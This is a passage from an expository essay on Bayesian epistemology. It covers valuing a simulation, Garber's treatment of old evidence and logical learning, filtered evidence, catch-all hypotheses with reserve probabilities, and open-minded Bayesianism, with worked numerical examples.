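The calculation uses two independence assumptions. One is that, before the swarm, L is independent of h, so the agent gives L a probability of 0.3 whether or not h is true. If the agent ran the simulation before seeing any earthquakes, the result would leave h at 0.1, and the swarm would later take it to 0.51 or 0.05 as before. An agent might reject this assumption because it expects a true theory to predict the swarm more often than a false one. If it gives L a probability of 0.5 when h is true, the effective likelihood is 0.5 and the swarm raises h to 0.36 instead of 0.26.

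The other assumption is that the rivals' likelihood of 0.10 doesn't depend on L. This fails if the rivals use the same equations for magma flow, because a simulation of h would then also give information about their likelihood. In the extreme case, every rival gives the swarm the same probability as h does, and the probability of h stays at 0.1 whatever the simulation shows.

The likelihood also depends on how much the agent trusts the simulation. If the program may contain a bug, then after a result of 0.95 the likelihood is a weighted average of 0.95, for the case where the program is right, and the agent's estimate for the case where it is wrong.

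### What the calculation is worth

Suppose a bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if h is true. At a probability of 0.26 the agent should decline it. If the agent can run the simulation first, it will accept only after a result of 0.95, when the bet is worth 0.51. It expects this result with probability 0.45 and would then gain 0.11 on average, so the option of running the simulation is worth

0.455 × (0.514 − 0.4) ≈ 0.05

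The agent should run the simulation if it costs less than this value. An agent that did not update its opinion about L would use 0.3 instead of 0.455 and value the simulation at about 0.03, so it might skip a calculation worth doing.

The value depends on whether the result could change the decision.

| Price of the bet | Choice without the simulation | Value of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | accept | 0 |
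| 0.20 | accept | 0.08 |
| 0.26 | nearly indifferent | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | decline | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | decline | 0 |

The simulation's result doesn't change the agent's decision at 0.03, where it always accepts, or at 0.60, where it always declines. The simulation is most valuable when the agent is closest to indifferent between accepting and declining.

A rough calculation can be worth much less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a quick approximation is used to check whether L is true, and it is right 80% of the time both when L is true and when L is false. After a "yes", the probability of h is only 0.407, barely above the price of 0.4, and the approximation is worth about 0.003. At 90% accuracy it is worth about 0.03. Gaifman applied the same reasoning to the inscribed stones, but here the calculation bears on an empirical theory.

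### Old evidence

In the volcano example, the agent assigned its probabilities before the swarm, but often the evidence is much older than the theory. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves around the Sun slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The discrepancy is about 43 arcseconds per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for it. He and many others took this as strong support for the theory.

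The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians cannot explain why. By 1915 astronomers were certain of the discrepancy, so P(e) = 1. Conditioning on something already certain changes no probabilities, so the old evidence does nothing for the new theory. Glymour's other cases were Copernicus, who relied on ancient observations, and Newton, who relied on Kepler's laws. (Coming to consider a theory for the first time is a separate matter, which Bayesian philosophers of science sometimes discuss under the name "new theories", after Glymour's book, as de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, notes.)

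Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), separates two questions. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for general relativity today, when mentioning it no longer changes any physicist's mind. Garber thinks a counterfactual can answer this, since discovering the orbit would have raised physicists' confidence in the theory if they had not already known about it. The second is why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, which the counterfactual can't explain because Einstein already knew about the orbit.

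Garber answers that Einstein already knew e and learned a mathematical fact, that h implies e. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen this as soon as someone stated the theory, and would have taken it into account in the prior. Glymour's conclusion is correct for such a physicist. It is also correct for an ordinary physicist who builds a theory specifically to yield a known result, because finding that it does so is no surprise.

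The history fits this fairly well. Einstein had hoped since 1907 to explain Mercury's orbit, but in 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that an earlier version of the theory gave only 18 arcseconds, so he had good reason to be unsure what the final equations would give. Garber reports that Glymour himself suggested the Einstein case agrees with the idea, at the conference where Garber presented it.

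### Garber's added sentences

Garber needed a way for an agent to learn that h implies e. He first considered Good's proposal that probabilities evolve through thought. The agent would respond to the discovery by setting P(e | h) to 1 and adjusting its other probabilities to restore coherence. But it could do this in many ways. If P(h) is 0.4 and P(h and e) is 0.3, the agent can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. The proposal doesn't determine whether h becomes more or less probable. It also fails for old evidence, because P(e | h) is already 1 when e is certain, so the agent has nothing to adjust.

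Garber therefore keeps conditioning and changes the language. He compares the usual Bayesian ambition to building a scientific robot, with one language for all of science and logic. His own proposal is more like a pocket calculator, with a language that contains only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. These include h, e and a new sentence, "h implies e", which is treated as a unit with no internal structure, like "the book is red". Each possible state of the world is then a row of a truth table, and "h implies e" is true in some rows and false in others, so an agent can give it any probability without breaking the axioms.

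The user of the system knows what "implies" means, but so far the system places no constraint on it. Garber adds one rule:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B")

The rule gives probability zero to rows where A and "A implies B" are true but B is false. An agent that is certain of A and of "A implies B" must therefore be certain of B. Garber proves that the rule does not reintroduce logical omniscience, because some coherent assignment obeys it and gives every sentence of the form "A implies B" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

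He also proves that learning an implication can raise a theory's probability when the evidence is already certain. In his numerical example, e has probability 1 and the other probabilities are as follows.

| h | "h implies e" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 |
| true | false | 0.1 |
| false | true | 0.1 |
| false | false | 0.5 |

The theory h starts with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the agent learns that h implies e, it deletes the second and fourth rows, and the probability of h rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

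The agent must still know all the truths that depend only on "and", "or" and "not". If A entails B by the rules for these words alone, the agent must therefore be certain that "if A then B" is true, yet it may doubt that A entails B. Garber sees no formal contradiction in this, since a sentence can be true without being a logical truth, but he offers an optional rule that removes the oddity.

### When an implication should count in favour

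Garber's theorem shows only that learning "h implies e" can raise the probability of h. Moving weight between the rows of the table can produce other assignments that obey the same rule but in which learning "h implies e" leaves the probability of h unchanged or lowers it. In the table above, every row where e is false already has probability 0, so the rule adds no constraint. With old evidence, the system handles "h implies e" like any other sentence correlated with h.

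Discovering that a hypothesis h implies evidence e raises the probability of h if and only if the agent thinks the implication is more likely to hold if h is true than if h is false. In Garber's table, these two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.17. Garber admits that he could not find an illuminating description of when one should always expect this. For instance, a hypothesis in biology that turned out to imply Kepler's laws need not become more credible.

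Richard Jeffrey, and later John Earman, looked for conditions under which learning that h implies e must raise h's probability. They allowed for the possibility that h instead implies "not e". Suppose the agent knows that h implies either e or "not e" and gives each a probability of 0.5. Since e is certain, h must be false if it implies "not e". All of h's probability, say 0.4, therefore falls on the case where h implies e, so learning that h implies e raises h's probability to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The argument still works if h may imply neither, provided that learning that h implies one or the other would not by itself make h less probable. Learning that h implies e supports h because h could have contradicted e, as Einstein and Besso's earlier version did.

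Many theories only make the evidence highly probable, so "implies" is too strong. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) replaced it with "h adequately explains e" and also considered whether the best rival explains e, which gives four cases. They assumed that h is more probable in either case where it explains e than in either case where it does not, with one tie allowed. It follows that learning that h explains e raises the probability of h. But the assumptions are close to this conclusion, and a critic of Garber could reject them for the same reasons.

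Also in 2015, Jan Sprenger combined Garber's idea with the counterfactual one, judging the discovery by the probabilities the scientist would have had without knowing the evidence. The volcano example shows why this helps. Before the swarm, h and L were independent. After it, the probability of L is 0.89 if h is true and still 0.30 if h is false, so the condition for h to become more probable holds. We don't have to assume this condition directly, because it follows from the two independence assumptions and the fact that L makes the swarm more likely under h. But Sprenger's approach requires someone to say how probable Mercury's motion would have seemed to a physicist in 1915 who had never heard of it, and there may be no definite answer.

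*Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that the solutions of Hartmann and Fitelson and of Sprenger are either unsound or insufficiently motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), rejects the whole approach and argues that classical Bayesianism already solves the problem in a straightforward way. Classical Bayesianism may well explain why Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, but it assumes that the reasoner has the likelihood. In early November 1915, Einstein knew the orbit and had most of the theory, but he had not yet calculated what the theory predicted for the orbit. Explaining how that calculation should have changed his confidence requires some account of logical learning, even if Garber's is not the right one.

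Glymour granted that discovering a logical connection is what matters, but thought degrees of belief were the least interesting part. He wanted to know which connections make evidence relevant. In his own theory, evidence supports a hypothesis relative to an auxiliary theory that links the two. Garber replied that almost any data can support almost any hypothesis in this way, since one can invent an auxiliary theory that, for example, maps sociological measurements onto physical quantities. These connections must therefore be ranked, and conditional probabilities provide a ranking.

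### The cost of finding the implication

Garber treats "h implies e" as something the agent learns all at once, so nothing in the system represents the weeks of work before the agent learns it. If that work is sure to give an answer, the table contains enough to calculate its value. For a bet that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if h is true, settling whether h implies e is worth 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.10.

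A search for a derivation may also end without an answer. Suppose that if h implies e, a month of work has a 50% chance of finding the derivation. If the agent finds nothing in that month, the probability that h implies e falls from 0.4 to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the failure carries no other information about h, the probability of h should fall from 0.40 to 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.31, even though the agent has neither observed nor proved anything. To represent this change in Garber's system, one must add sentences about the search, with probabilities for how long it takes to succeed.

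### When somebody else selects the proofs

So far the agent has chosen its own calculations. If someone else decides which results to show it, conditioning on each result can leave it with badly wrong probabilities.

Suppose an agent gives an unsettled sentence A a probability of 1/2. A prover has a supply of theorems that the agent hasn't seen, and the agent considers each one as likely to be true as false, and independent of A. If B is one of these theorems, "if A then B" is also a theorem, and the prover shows the agent only that. The agent rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which lowers the probability of A to 1/3. The prover then uses another theorem, C, to show "if not A, then C", which raises the probability back to 1/2. Using a third theorem in the same way as C raises it to 2/3. The prover can keep moving the probability up and down, using only true statements, until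 the supply of theorems runs out.

The standard remedy is to condition on being told a fact as well as on the fact itself. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat behind another door, opens door 3. Conditioning only on "there is a goat behind door 3" leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely. But the host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and would have opened it only half the time if the car is behind door 1, so the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 2/3.

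The mathematician Sam Eisenstat built a computable prior over sentences that uses this remedy and resists steering by a prover. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski calls it dumb because it barely generalises. It expects to be shown any general law directly and does not infer laws from their instances. Demski asks whether a better prior could do both, and argues that no reasoner who updates by Bayes's rule can satisfy four conditions at once:

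- The listener gives some probability to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a program can generate.
- The listener believes the speaker is honest, so P(X | the speaker claims X) = 1.
- P(X) and P(not X) never add up to more than 1.
- A program can compute the listener's probabilities.

By the first condition, the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is reciting all the theorems of Peano arithmetic in a certain order. This hypothesis makes the next statement easy to predict. If the speaker does recite the theorems, the other hypotheses fail one by one, and the probability of this one eventually exceeds, say, 0.9. The listener then gives each theorem a probability of at least 0.9 of being stated eventually. Because the listener trusts the speaker, it must already give every theorem a probability of at least 0.9 of being true, and every refutable sentence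 at most 0.1. A program that computed these probabilities could separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Demski calls this a theorem or conjecture, and notes that the first condition may need to require positive weight on one particular ordering of the theorems. Some readers blamed the honesty condition, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. One proposed trusting only what the speaker will say within the next thousand steps, which might be feasible to compute. Demski found this unsatisfying because such an agent could not even suspect that the speaker is always honest. He also argued that treating honesty as only one possibility among others doesn't solve the problem, since the probabilities conditional on honesty would still be uncomputable.

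The result limits how far the volcano example can be extended. The agent in that example kept h, L and e in one table of four rows, which is why its probabilities before and after the simulation agreed. No program that trusts the reports it receives can keep a similar table for all of arithmetic and every computable way reports about arithmetic might arrive. A designer can keep the table small, as Garber did, or restrict the hypotheses about the speaker, as Eisenstat's prior in effect does. Logical induction instead drops the requirement that the probabilities form one consistent set at each moment. A logical inductor takes in each sentence without any record of who chose to report it, but it would still learn the correct 2/3 from the results of a long series of Monty Hall games, because a trader could profit from prices that kept doors 1 and 2 equal.

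## Keeping some probability for hypotheses not on the list

In the volcano example, the rival theories together gave the earthquake swarm a probability of 0.10. An agent can calculate such a figure if it has listed the rivals, but the true theory may be one that nobody has stated yet. To allow for this, the agent can add the *catch-all hypothesis*, "something not on my list is true", and give it some probability, called the *reserve*. To apply Bayes's rule, the agent then needs a likelihood for the catch-all, which makes no predictions of its own.

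### Jaynes's box of faulty parts

Jaynes (2003) gives the best-known advice on incomplete lists of hypotheses in *Probability Theory*. He presents probability theory as the rules of reasoning for an imaginary robot that draws conclusions only from the information its users supply.

*Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft of the book's fourth chapter, gives the robot a problem Jaynes adapted from Good. Ten machines produce one faulty part in six, and an eleventh produces one in three. Someone picks an unlabelled box and tests parts from it. The robot starts with probability 10/11 for "one in six" and 1/11 for "one in three". Each faulty part doubles the odds in favour of "one in three".

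If fifty parts in a row are faulty, these odds reach about 10^14 to 1. In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a section of the finished chapter, Jaynes says common sense rejects this conclusion. A box with one faulty part in three would produce such a run about once in 10^24 attempts, so a person would suspect another explanation. The robot cannot consider one, because its users told it there were only two possibilities.

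Jaynes adds a third hypothesis, that the machine has gone badly wrong and 99% of the parts it makes are faulty, and gives it a prior of one in a million. If every part drawn is faulty, the probabilities change as follows.

| Faulty parts drawn | One in six | One in three | 99 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.0005 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
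| 11 | 0.002 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 15 | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

"One in three" overtakes "one in six" on the fourth draw, and "99 in 100" overtakes both on the eleventh. The new hypothesis, "99 in 100", has almost no effect at first because its probability is so small. But each faulty part nearly triples its odds against "one in three", and the probability of "one in three" starts to fall after the seventh draw. An inspector who stops as soon as the odds for "one in three" pass 4 to 1 will stop at the sixth draw and won't see that fall.

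Jaynes compared the third hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which nobody uses until there is a fire. He recommended that users add a particular hypothesis when there is a good chance that the robot will need to be sceptical. This is narrower than "always leave some probability for something else", as his advice is sometimes summarised. He thought significance tests could make a robot sceptical automatically, but for most problems he preferred one that believes what it is told. A robot that became sceptical without its users' control might reject a true and important fact because it was startling.

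His third hypothesis is also fully specified, so it has a likelihood for every possible result. This makes the calculation possible, but it also means that the hypothesis can help detect only one kind of fault. Suppose 60 of the first 100 parts are faulty. Each sound part lowers the odds of "99 in 100" against "one in three" by a factor of about 67, so the 40 sound parts rule it out. The robot ends up practically certain of "one in three", although such a box would almost never produce 60 faulty parts. According to Jaynes, the odds of the third hypothesis against "one in three" rise in the long run only if more than about 79% of the parts are faulty.

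### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

Jaynes's other example, in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, uses a vaguer alternative hypothesis. In a reported telepathy experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed cards, with a one-in-five probability of being right each time by chance. Chance alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly got 9,410 right, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

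The hypothesis that she was telepathic and guessed right 25.36% of the time, the rate in the report, makes the data about 10^136 times more probable than chance does. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at only about one in 10^10, but if these were the only two hypotheses, he would still have to be almost certain that she was telepathic.

But readers of the report also consider other explanations. Someone may have kept bad records, reported only the good days or invented the data, or Mrs Stewart may have used a mirror. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it, and assumes that they explain the data as well as telepathy does. Suppose deception has a prior of one in 10,000. The data then make chance negligible but leave the odds at a million to one in favour of deception over telepathy. A more extreme score would only move more probability from chance to deception,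 so a sensational report does little to persuade a sceptic. To persuade one, the experimenters must make deception less probable than telepathy before anyone looks at the score, for instance through better controls.

Jaynes had himself made a claim that people at first did not believe. He and his colleague Larry Bretthorst said that their way of analysing magnetic resonance signals improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. They then gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

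"Deception" is closer to a catch-all than the broken machine is, because nobody has to say how the mirror worked. Jaynes still had to give it a likelihood, and he chose one that fits the reported score. If deception could have produced any score from 0 to 37,100 with equal probability, its likelihood would be about 180 times lower. The telepathy hypothesis has the same problem, since its rate of 25.36% also came from the data. With the priors above, deception would remain far more probable than telepathy even if only deception's likelihood were reduced.

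### A stand-in likelihood

An agent can treat a catch-all in the same way by choosing a *stand-in likelihood*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible result in case no listed hypothesis is true. Suppose an agent lists two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 80% of the time and that it does so 90% of the time. The agent gives each a prior of 0.495, leaving a reserve of 0.01 for the catch-all. As its stand-in, the agent treats all sequences of 100 tosses as equally likely, so each has probability 1/2^100.

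The coin then lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the sequence | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% heads | 0.495 | 1.7 × 10^-34 | 0.01 |
| 90% heads | 0.495 | 1.8 × 10^-43 | about 10^-11 |
| Catch-all | 0.01 | 7.9 × 10^-31 | 0.99 |

The reserve rises from 1% to about 99%. Without the reserve, the agent would have given "80% heads" a probability of more than 0.999999998, because the only other hypothesis on its list fits the data even worse.

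The result depends on which hypothesis stands in for "something else". Schiffels (2017) explains the difficulty with choosing whichever alternative fits the data best, which is what Jaynes called the sure-thing hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the tosses had to come out exactly as they did, in that order, so the data have probability 1. If the agent used it as the stand-in, the reserve would rise sharply for every coin. For example, ten tosses with eight heads would raise it from 0.01 to 0.65, although the 80% hypothesis predicts that proportion of heads.

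A milder version uses the best-fitting member of a limited class as the rival. Schiffels works through a case equivalent to 55 heads in 100 tosses. A fair coin gives that number of heads a probability of 0.048, and the best-fitting biased coin, with a heads rate of 0.55, gives it 0.08. With equal priors, the probability that the coin is fair falls to about 0.38. No result could have raised it above 1/2, because the rival is chosen after the tosses and so never fits worse. The rival is also not a real hypothesis, because its probabilities add up to more than 1. For a single toss, the best-fitting coin gives heads a probability of 1 if the toss lands heads and tails a probability of 1 if it lands tails, for a total of 2. A rival whose probabilities for all possible sequences add up to 1 must fit some of them poorly, so a listed hypothesis can fit those sequences better.

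The uniform stand-in meets this requirement but misrepresents what the agent doesn't know. An unlisted hypothesis might predict the tosses better than anything on the list, but an agent who uses the stand-in assumes that unlisted hypotheses as a group predict nothing. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought the true likelihood of a catch-all could not be found, because finding it would require predicting the future of science.

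### Reporting only relative odds

Salmon therefore proposed, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), that scientists compare the theories they have and leave the catch-all out of the calculation. Abner Shimony had suggested in *Scientific Inference* (1970) that the catch-all should not have a numerical probability. The odds form of Bayes's rule, used in Gaifman's primality example, allows the comparisons Salmon proposed because it does not contain P(e), the only term that depends on the full list.

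*Statistics, Foundations of*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the usual form of Bayes' rule follows from the odds form if we assume the two hypotheses are the only possibilities. This assumption is reasonable for a medical test, since a patient either has the disease or does not. If one person in 1,000 is infected and a positive result is 47.5 times as likely in an infected person, the odds of infection after a positive result are about 1 to 21, or a probability of about 0.045. A list of scientific theories, however, rarely covers every possibility.

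For the coin, the tosses favour "80% heads" over "90% heads" by about 940 million to one. This ratio stays correct however many hypotheses the agent adds later, but it doesn't show that both hypotheses are bad. Odds against individual rivals can also mislead when there are many of them. In Jaynes's example, a hypothesis is 100 times as probable as each of its 1,000 alternatives. Together the alternatives are ten times as probable as the hypothesis, so its probability is only 1/11.

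Relative odds also do not determine how much to stake. Suppose a ticket costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the next toss lands heads. If the truth is on the list, the ticket is worth about 80 cents and the agent should buy it. The decision therefore depends on the probability that the truth is on the list, which this method leaves out. Salmon's proposal suits a scientist choosing which theory to work on next, but it is not enough for someone deciding whether to bet.

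### Checking whether the list keeps its promises

Each listed hypothesis implies how well it should predict if it is true, so the agent can check it without describing any alternative. The statistician George Box argued for such checks in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He separated estimation, which assumes that the model is right, from criticism, which compares the data with the model's predictions. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), defend a similar procedure, in which an analyst fits a model, simulates new data from it and looks for differences between the simulated and real data.

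If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, 100 tosses should give 80 heads with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The actual 60 is five standard deviations too low, and the probability of 60 or fewer heads is about 3.6 in a million. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, 60 is ten standard deviations too low. The bell curve that statisticians often use as an approximation would give less than a tenth of the correct probability for the 80% coin. Jaynes warns about the same error in the telepathy data, where the approximation exaggerates the odds against chance by a factor of more than 100 million.

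The agent can also score a hypothesis by its surprise, which is the sum of −log2 of the probability the hypothesis gave to each toss's result. Lower scores are better. If the 80% hypothesis were true, its surprise over 100 tosses would be about 72 bits, give or take 8, but the actual figure is 112. An agent that gave heads and tails 50% each would have scored 100. This check also works when the hypotheses concern something more complicated than a count, as long as each one gives probabilities for what the agent observes.

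Neither check needs a reserve or a stand-in likelihood, which is their main advantage. But they don't give a probability that the list is incomplete. The agent must also decide in advance which features of the data to check and how large a miss should count as an alarm. If it checks twenty independent features and treats any result with a probability below 0.05 as an alarm, it will get at least one false alarm about 64% of the time when the hypothesis is true.

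A failed check is also a poor reason to stop using a hypothesis. Astronomers knew for more than fifty years that Mercury did not move quite as Newton's theory predicted. They rightly kept using the theory to predict the positions of planets, since they had nothing to replace it with. Gelman and Shalizi recommend using a failed check to improve the model.

### Tosses that alternate

Now suppose the agent's list also includes the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The three listed hypotheses have priors of 0.33 each, and the reserve is again 0.01. The coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses, starting with heads.

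Almost anyone watching would conclude that the coin is not being tossed fairly. But the fair coin and the stand-in both give this sequence a probability of 1/2^100, as they do every other sequence of that length, so the odds between them remain 33 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. The reserve rises to about 0.03 because the sequence all but rules out the two biased coins, and it stays there however long the pattern continues.

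The simple checks fail as well. The sequence has exactly 50 heads, the number expected from a fair coin. Its surprise under a fair coin is 100 bits, but so is that of every other sequence of 100 tosses, so that check can never rule out a fair coin. Counting switches between heads and tails does work, if the agent thinks to do it. A fair coin should switch about 49.5 times in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 5, and this one switches 99 times.

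The agent could build the same idea into the stand-in by assuming that the coin switches between heads and tails at some fixed but unknown rate, with all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of n strictly alternating tosses is then 1/(2n) instead of 1/2^n, and the reserve becomes more probable than the fair coin on the tenth toss. A coin that repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, tails still goes undetected because it switches about half the time, so the new stand-in predicts it slightly worse than the fair-coin hypothesis does.

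Further improvements can catch this pattern and many others but will always miss some, since for any computable prior a program can generate a sequence that the prior predicts badly. Collecting more data may not help either. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes points out that a hundred computer programs could use fixed rules to generate events that seem to occur at random times, matching the expected frequencies and showing no sign of correlation. Someone who didn't know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it just by recording more events. A low reserve is therefore evidence only against the kinds of failure that the stand-in can detect.

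### How large the reserve should be

An agent can base the reserve on how often similar lists have left out the true hypothesis. If three of the last thirty boxes had a fault that no one had listed, 0.1 is a sensible starting point. This is probably too low, because the record omits faults that nobody noticed.

The size of the reserve also affects how soon the alarm comes and how often it is false. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, each toss multiplies the odds of the catch-all against "80% heads" by about 1.09 on average. A reserve of 0.01 overtakes the 80% hypothesis after about 46 tosses, and a reserve of one in a million after about 155. Each tenfold cut in the reserve adds about 27 tosses.

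The probability of a false alarm has a simple upper limit. Suppose the 80% hypothesis is true, and divide the stand-in's probability for the tosses by that hypothesis's own probability for them. The average of this ratio over all possible sequences, weighted by their probability under the 80% hypothesis, is exactly 1. The reserve can overtake only if the ratio reaches 0.495/0.01, or 49.5. Since the ratio is never negative and averages 1, the probability that it reaches 49.5 is at most 1/49.5, or about 2%. A theorem extends this limit to an agent that checks after every toss and never stops. With a reserve of one in a million, the limit is one in 500,000. A small reserve is better if data are easy to get and false alarms do a lot of harm, but a reserve of one in a million is useless if the agent has to act after a few dozen observations.

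The reserve also shrinks when the listed hypotheses predict well. If the first 100 tosses include 80 heads, the reserve falls from 0.01 to about 10^-10. If someone then swaps the coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time, the reserve needs about 270 more tosses to overtake the listed hypotheses. Checking only the latest 100 tosses would reveal the problem much sooner. The agent could instead keep the reserve from falling below some minimum, but it would then no longer be following Bayes's rule.

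### What the agent can do with an alarm

After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the agent gives the catch-all a probability of 0.99, and the stand-in gives heads a probability of 1/2. The 70-cent ticket is then worth about 50 cents, so the agent is right to decline it. But the agent would also decline a ticket at 55 cents, even though 60% of the tosses have landed heads. The stand-in predicts the next toss poorly, although it was good enough to show that the list had failed.

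A high reserve is more useful as a reason to change how the agent works. The agent can make smaller bets, put off irreversible decisions, check its instruments and look for new hypotheses. If it finds one, it must decide how to divide the reserve. An alarm that only alerts a person avoids much of the danger that worried Jaynes, because the users still decide what the robot should doubt.

It is harder to calculate how much effort to spend on the search. The agent in the volcano example could value a simulation because it knew the two possible results and what it would do after each. An agent searching for an unlisted hypothesis doesn't know the possible results in advance. It can estimate the search's value from how much effort earlier searches took and how much they improved its predictions, which again requires a record of similar cases.

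## Adding a new hypothesis and redistributing probability

After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the agent gives the catch-all a probability of 0.99. Suppose it now states a new hypothesis, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. It must decide how much of that 0.99 to give the new hypothesis.

The agent can split the original reserve of 0.01 in half and rerun Bayes's rule on all 100 tosses. It can also split the current reserve without rerunning the update.

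| Hypothesis | Before the addition | Split the original reserve and rerun | Split the current reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% heads | not listed | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Catch-all | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 80% heads | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The results differ because "60% heads" makes the tosses about 7.5 times as probable as the stand-in likelihood does. Rerunning the data counts this better fit in the new hypothesis's favor, while splitting the current reserve leaves it out. Splitting the reserve is therefore equivalent to rerunning the data with a prior of about one in 1,500 for "60% heads", instead of one in 200.

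Rerunning the data also changes the agent's earlier assumptions. If "60% heads" had made up half of the catch-all from the start, the catch-all would have given the tosses more than four times the probability the agent used. To be consistent with the probability the agent used, "60% heads" could have made up at most 13% of the original catch-all.

### Paying a hypothesis twice

The agent stated "60% heads" because 60 of the 100 tosses landed heads. If it then updates on those same tosses, they count twice, once in choosing the hypothesis and once in supporting it. Had there been 45 heads, the agent would have stated "45% heads" and given that hypothesis the same prior.

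A fairer calculation spreads the 0.005 over all the hypotheses the agent might have stated. If these are the 97 other whole-number percentages from 1 to 99, updating on the same data gives them a total probability of 0.48. Of that, "60% heads" gets only 0.04, and most of the rest goes to nearby rates such as 58% and 63%. So 0.88 is much too high for a hypothesis chosen this way.

New tosses avoid the problem because the agent has stated the hypothesis before seeing the results. If the agent splits the current reserve and the next 100 tosses include another 60 heads, the probability of "60% heads" rises from 0.49 to 0.88.

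The objection is weaker when the agent could not have adjusted the hypothesis to fit the data. General relativity has no constant that Einstein could have set to produce the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession, so that observation supported the theory even though it was made decades earlier. The agent should ask how many other hypotheses it would have been ready to propose if the data had been different.

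### Open-minded Bayesianism

Shimony's catch-all reserved probability for new theories. John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), described how a new theory could be "shaved off" from the catch-all, which supplies the new theory's probability and leaves the older theories' probabilities unchanged. Splitting the coin's current reserve follows this rule, so "80% heads" stays at 0.010.

Earman was not satisfied with shaving off, which gives each new theory part of the probability reserved for theories not yet proposed. If each new theory takes half of what remains, an initial reserve of 0.01 falls to about 0.00001 after ten theories, so later theories start with almost no chance. He also thought that shaving off does not describe scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically different from anything scientists had considered.

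Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, developed the idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. This result has a probability of 10^-10 for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so with equal priors the odds are 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless. The inspector then thinks of a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

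In the *vocal* version of the theory, the inspector includes the catch-all in her calculations but represents its prior and likelihood with unknown symbols. She cannot calculate the probability of any hypothesis, but the unknowns cancel when she compares two listed hypotheses. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she gives that hypothesis the prior it would have had at the start and updates again on the five test results. With equal priors for the three listed hypotheses, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

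Equal priors give the new hypothesis too high a starting probability. If the inspector thinks one batch of strips in 1,000 is contaminated, the odds in its favour fall to about six to one. At one in 10,000, a careless kitchen is again the more probable explanation.

In the *silent* version, the inspector leaves out the catch-all and assumes throughout that the truth is on her list. When she adds the contaminated-strips hypothesis, she directly chooses its current probability, say 0.9, and multiplies the others by 0.1. This is simpler, but it lets her choose 0.9 without consulting the five tests. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid in which she normally uses the silent version and switches to the vocal one whenever she adds a hypothesis.

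All three versions keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities. They also avoid Earman's worry about a shrinking reserve, but only because the reserve has no definite size. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept the drawback that their agent's beliefs are all conditional on the truth being on its list. As with Salmon's relative odds, the agent cannot use such beliefs to decide whether to buy a 70-cent ticket on heads.

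An ordinary Bayesian whose list contains the true hypothesis comes to make the same predictions as that hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that open-minded Bayesianism also loses this guarantee, because the agent may keep adding false hypotheses that fit the past too well. For example, after 100 coin tosses, it could add "the first 100 tosses had to come out exactly as they did, and the next will be tails". If the agent gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.005 and updates on the 100 tosses again, the hypothesis's probability rises to almost 1. If the next toss lands heads, the agent can add a similar hypothesis that fits all 101 tosses, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

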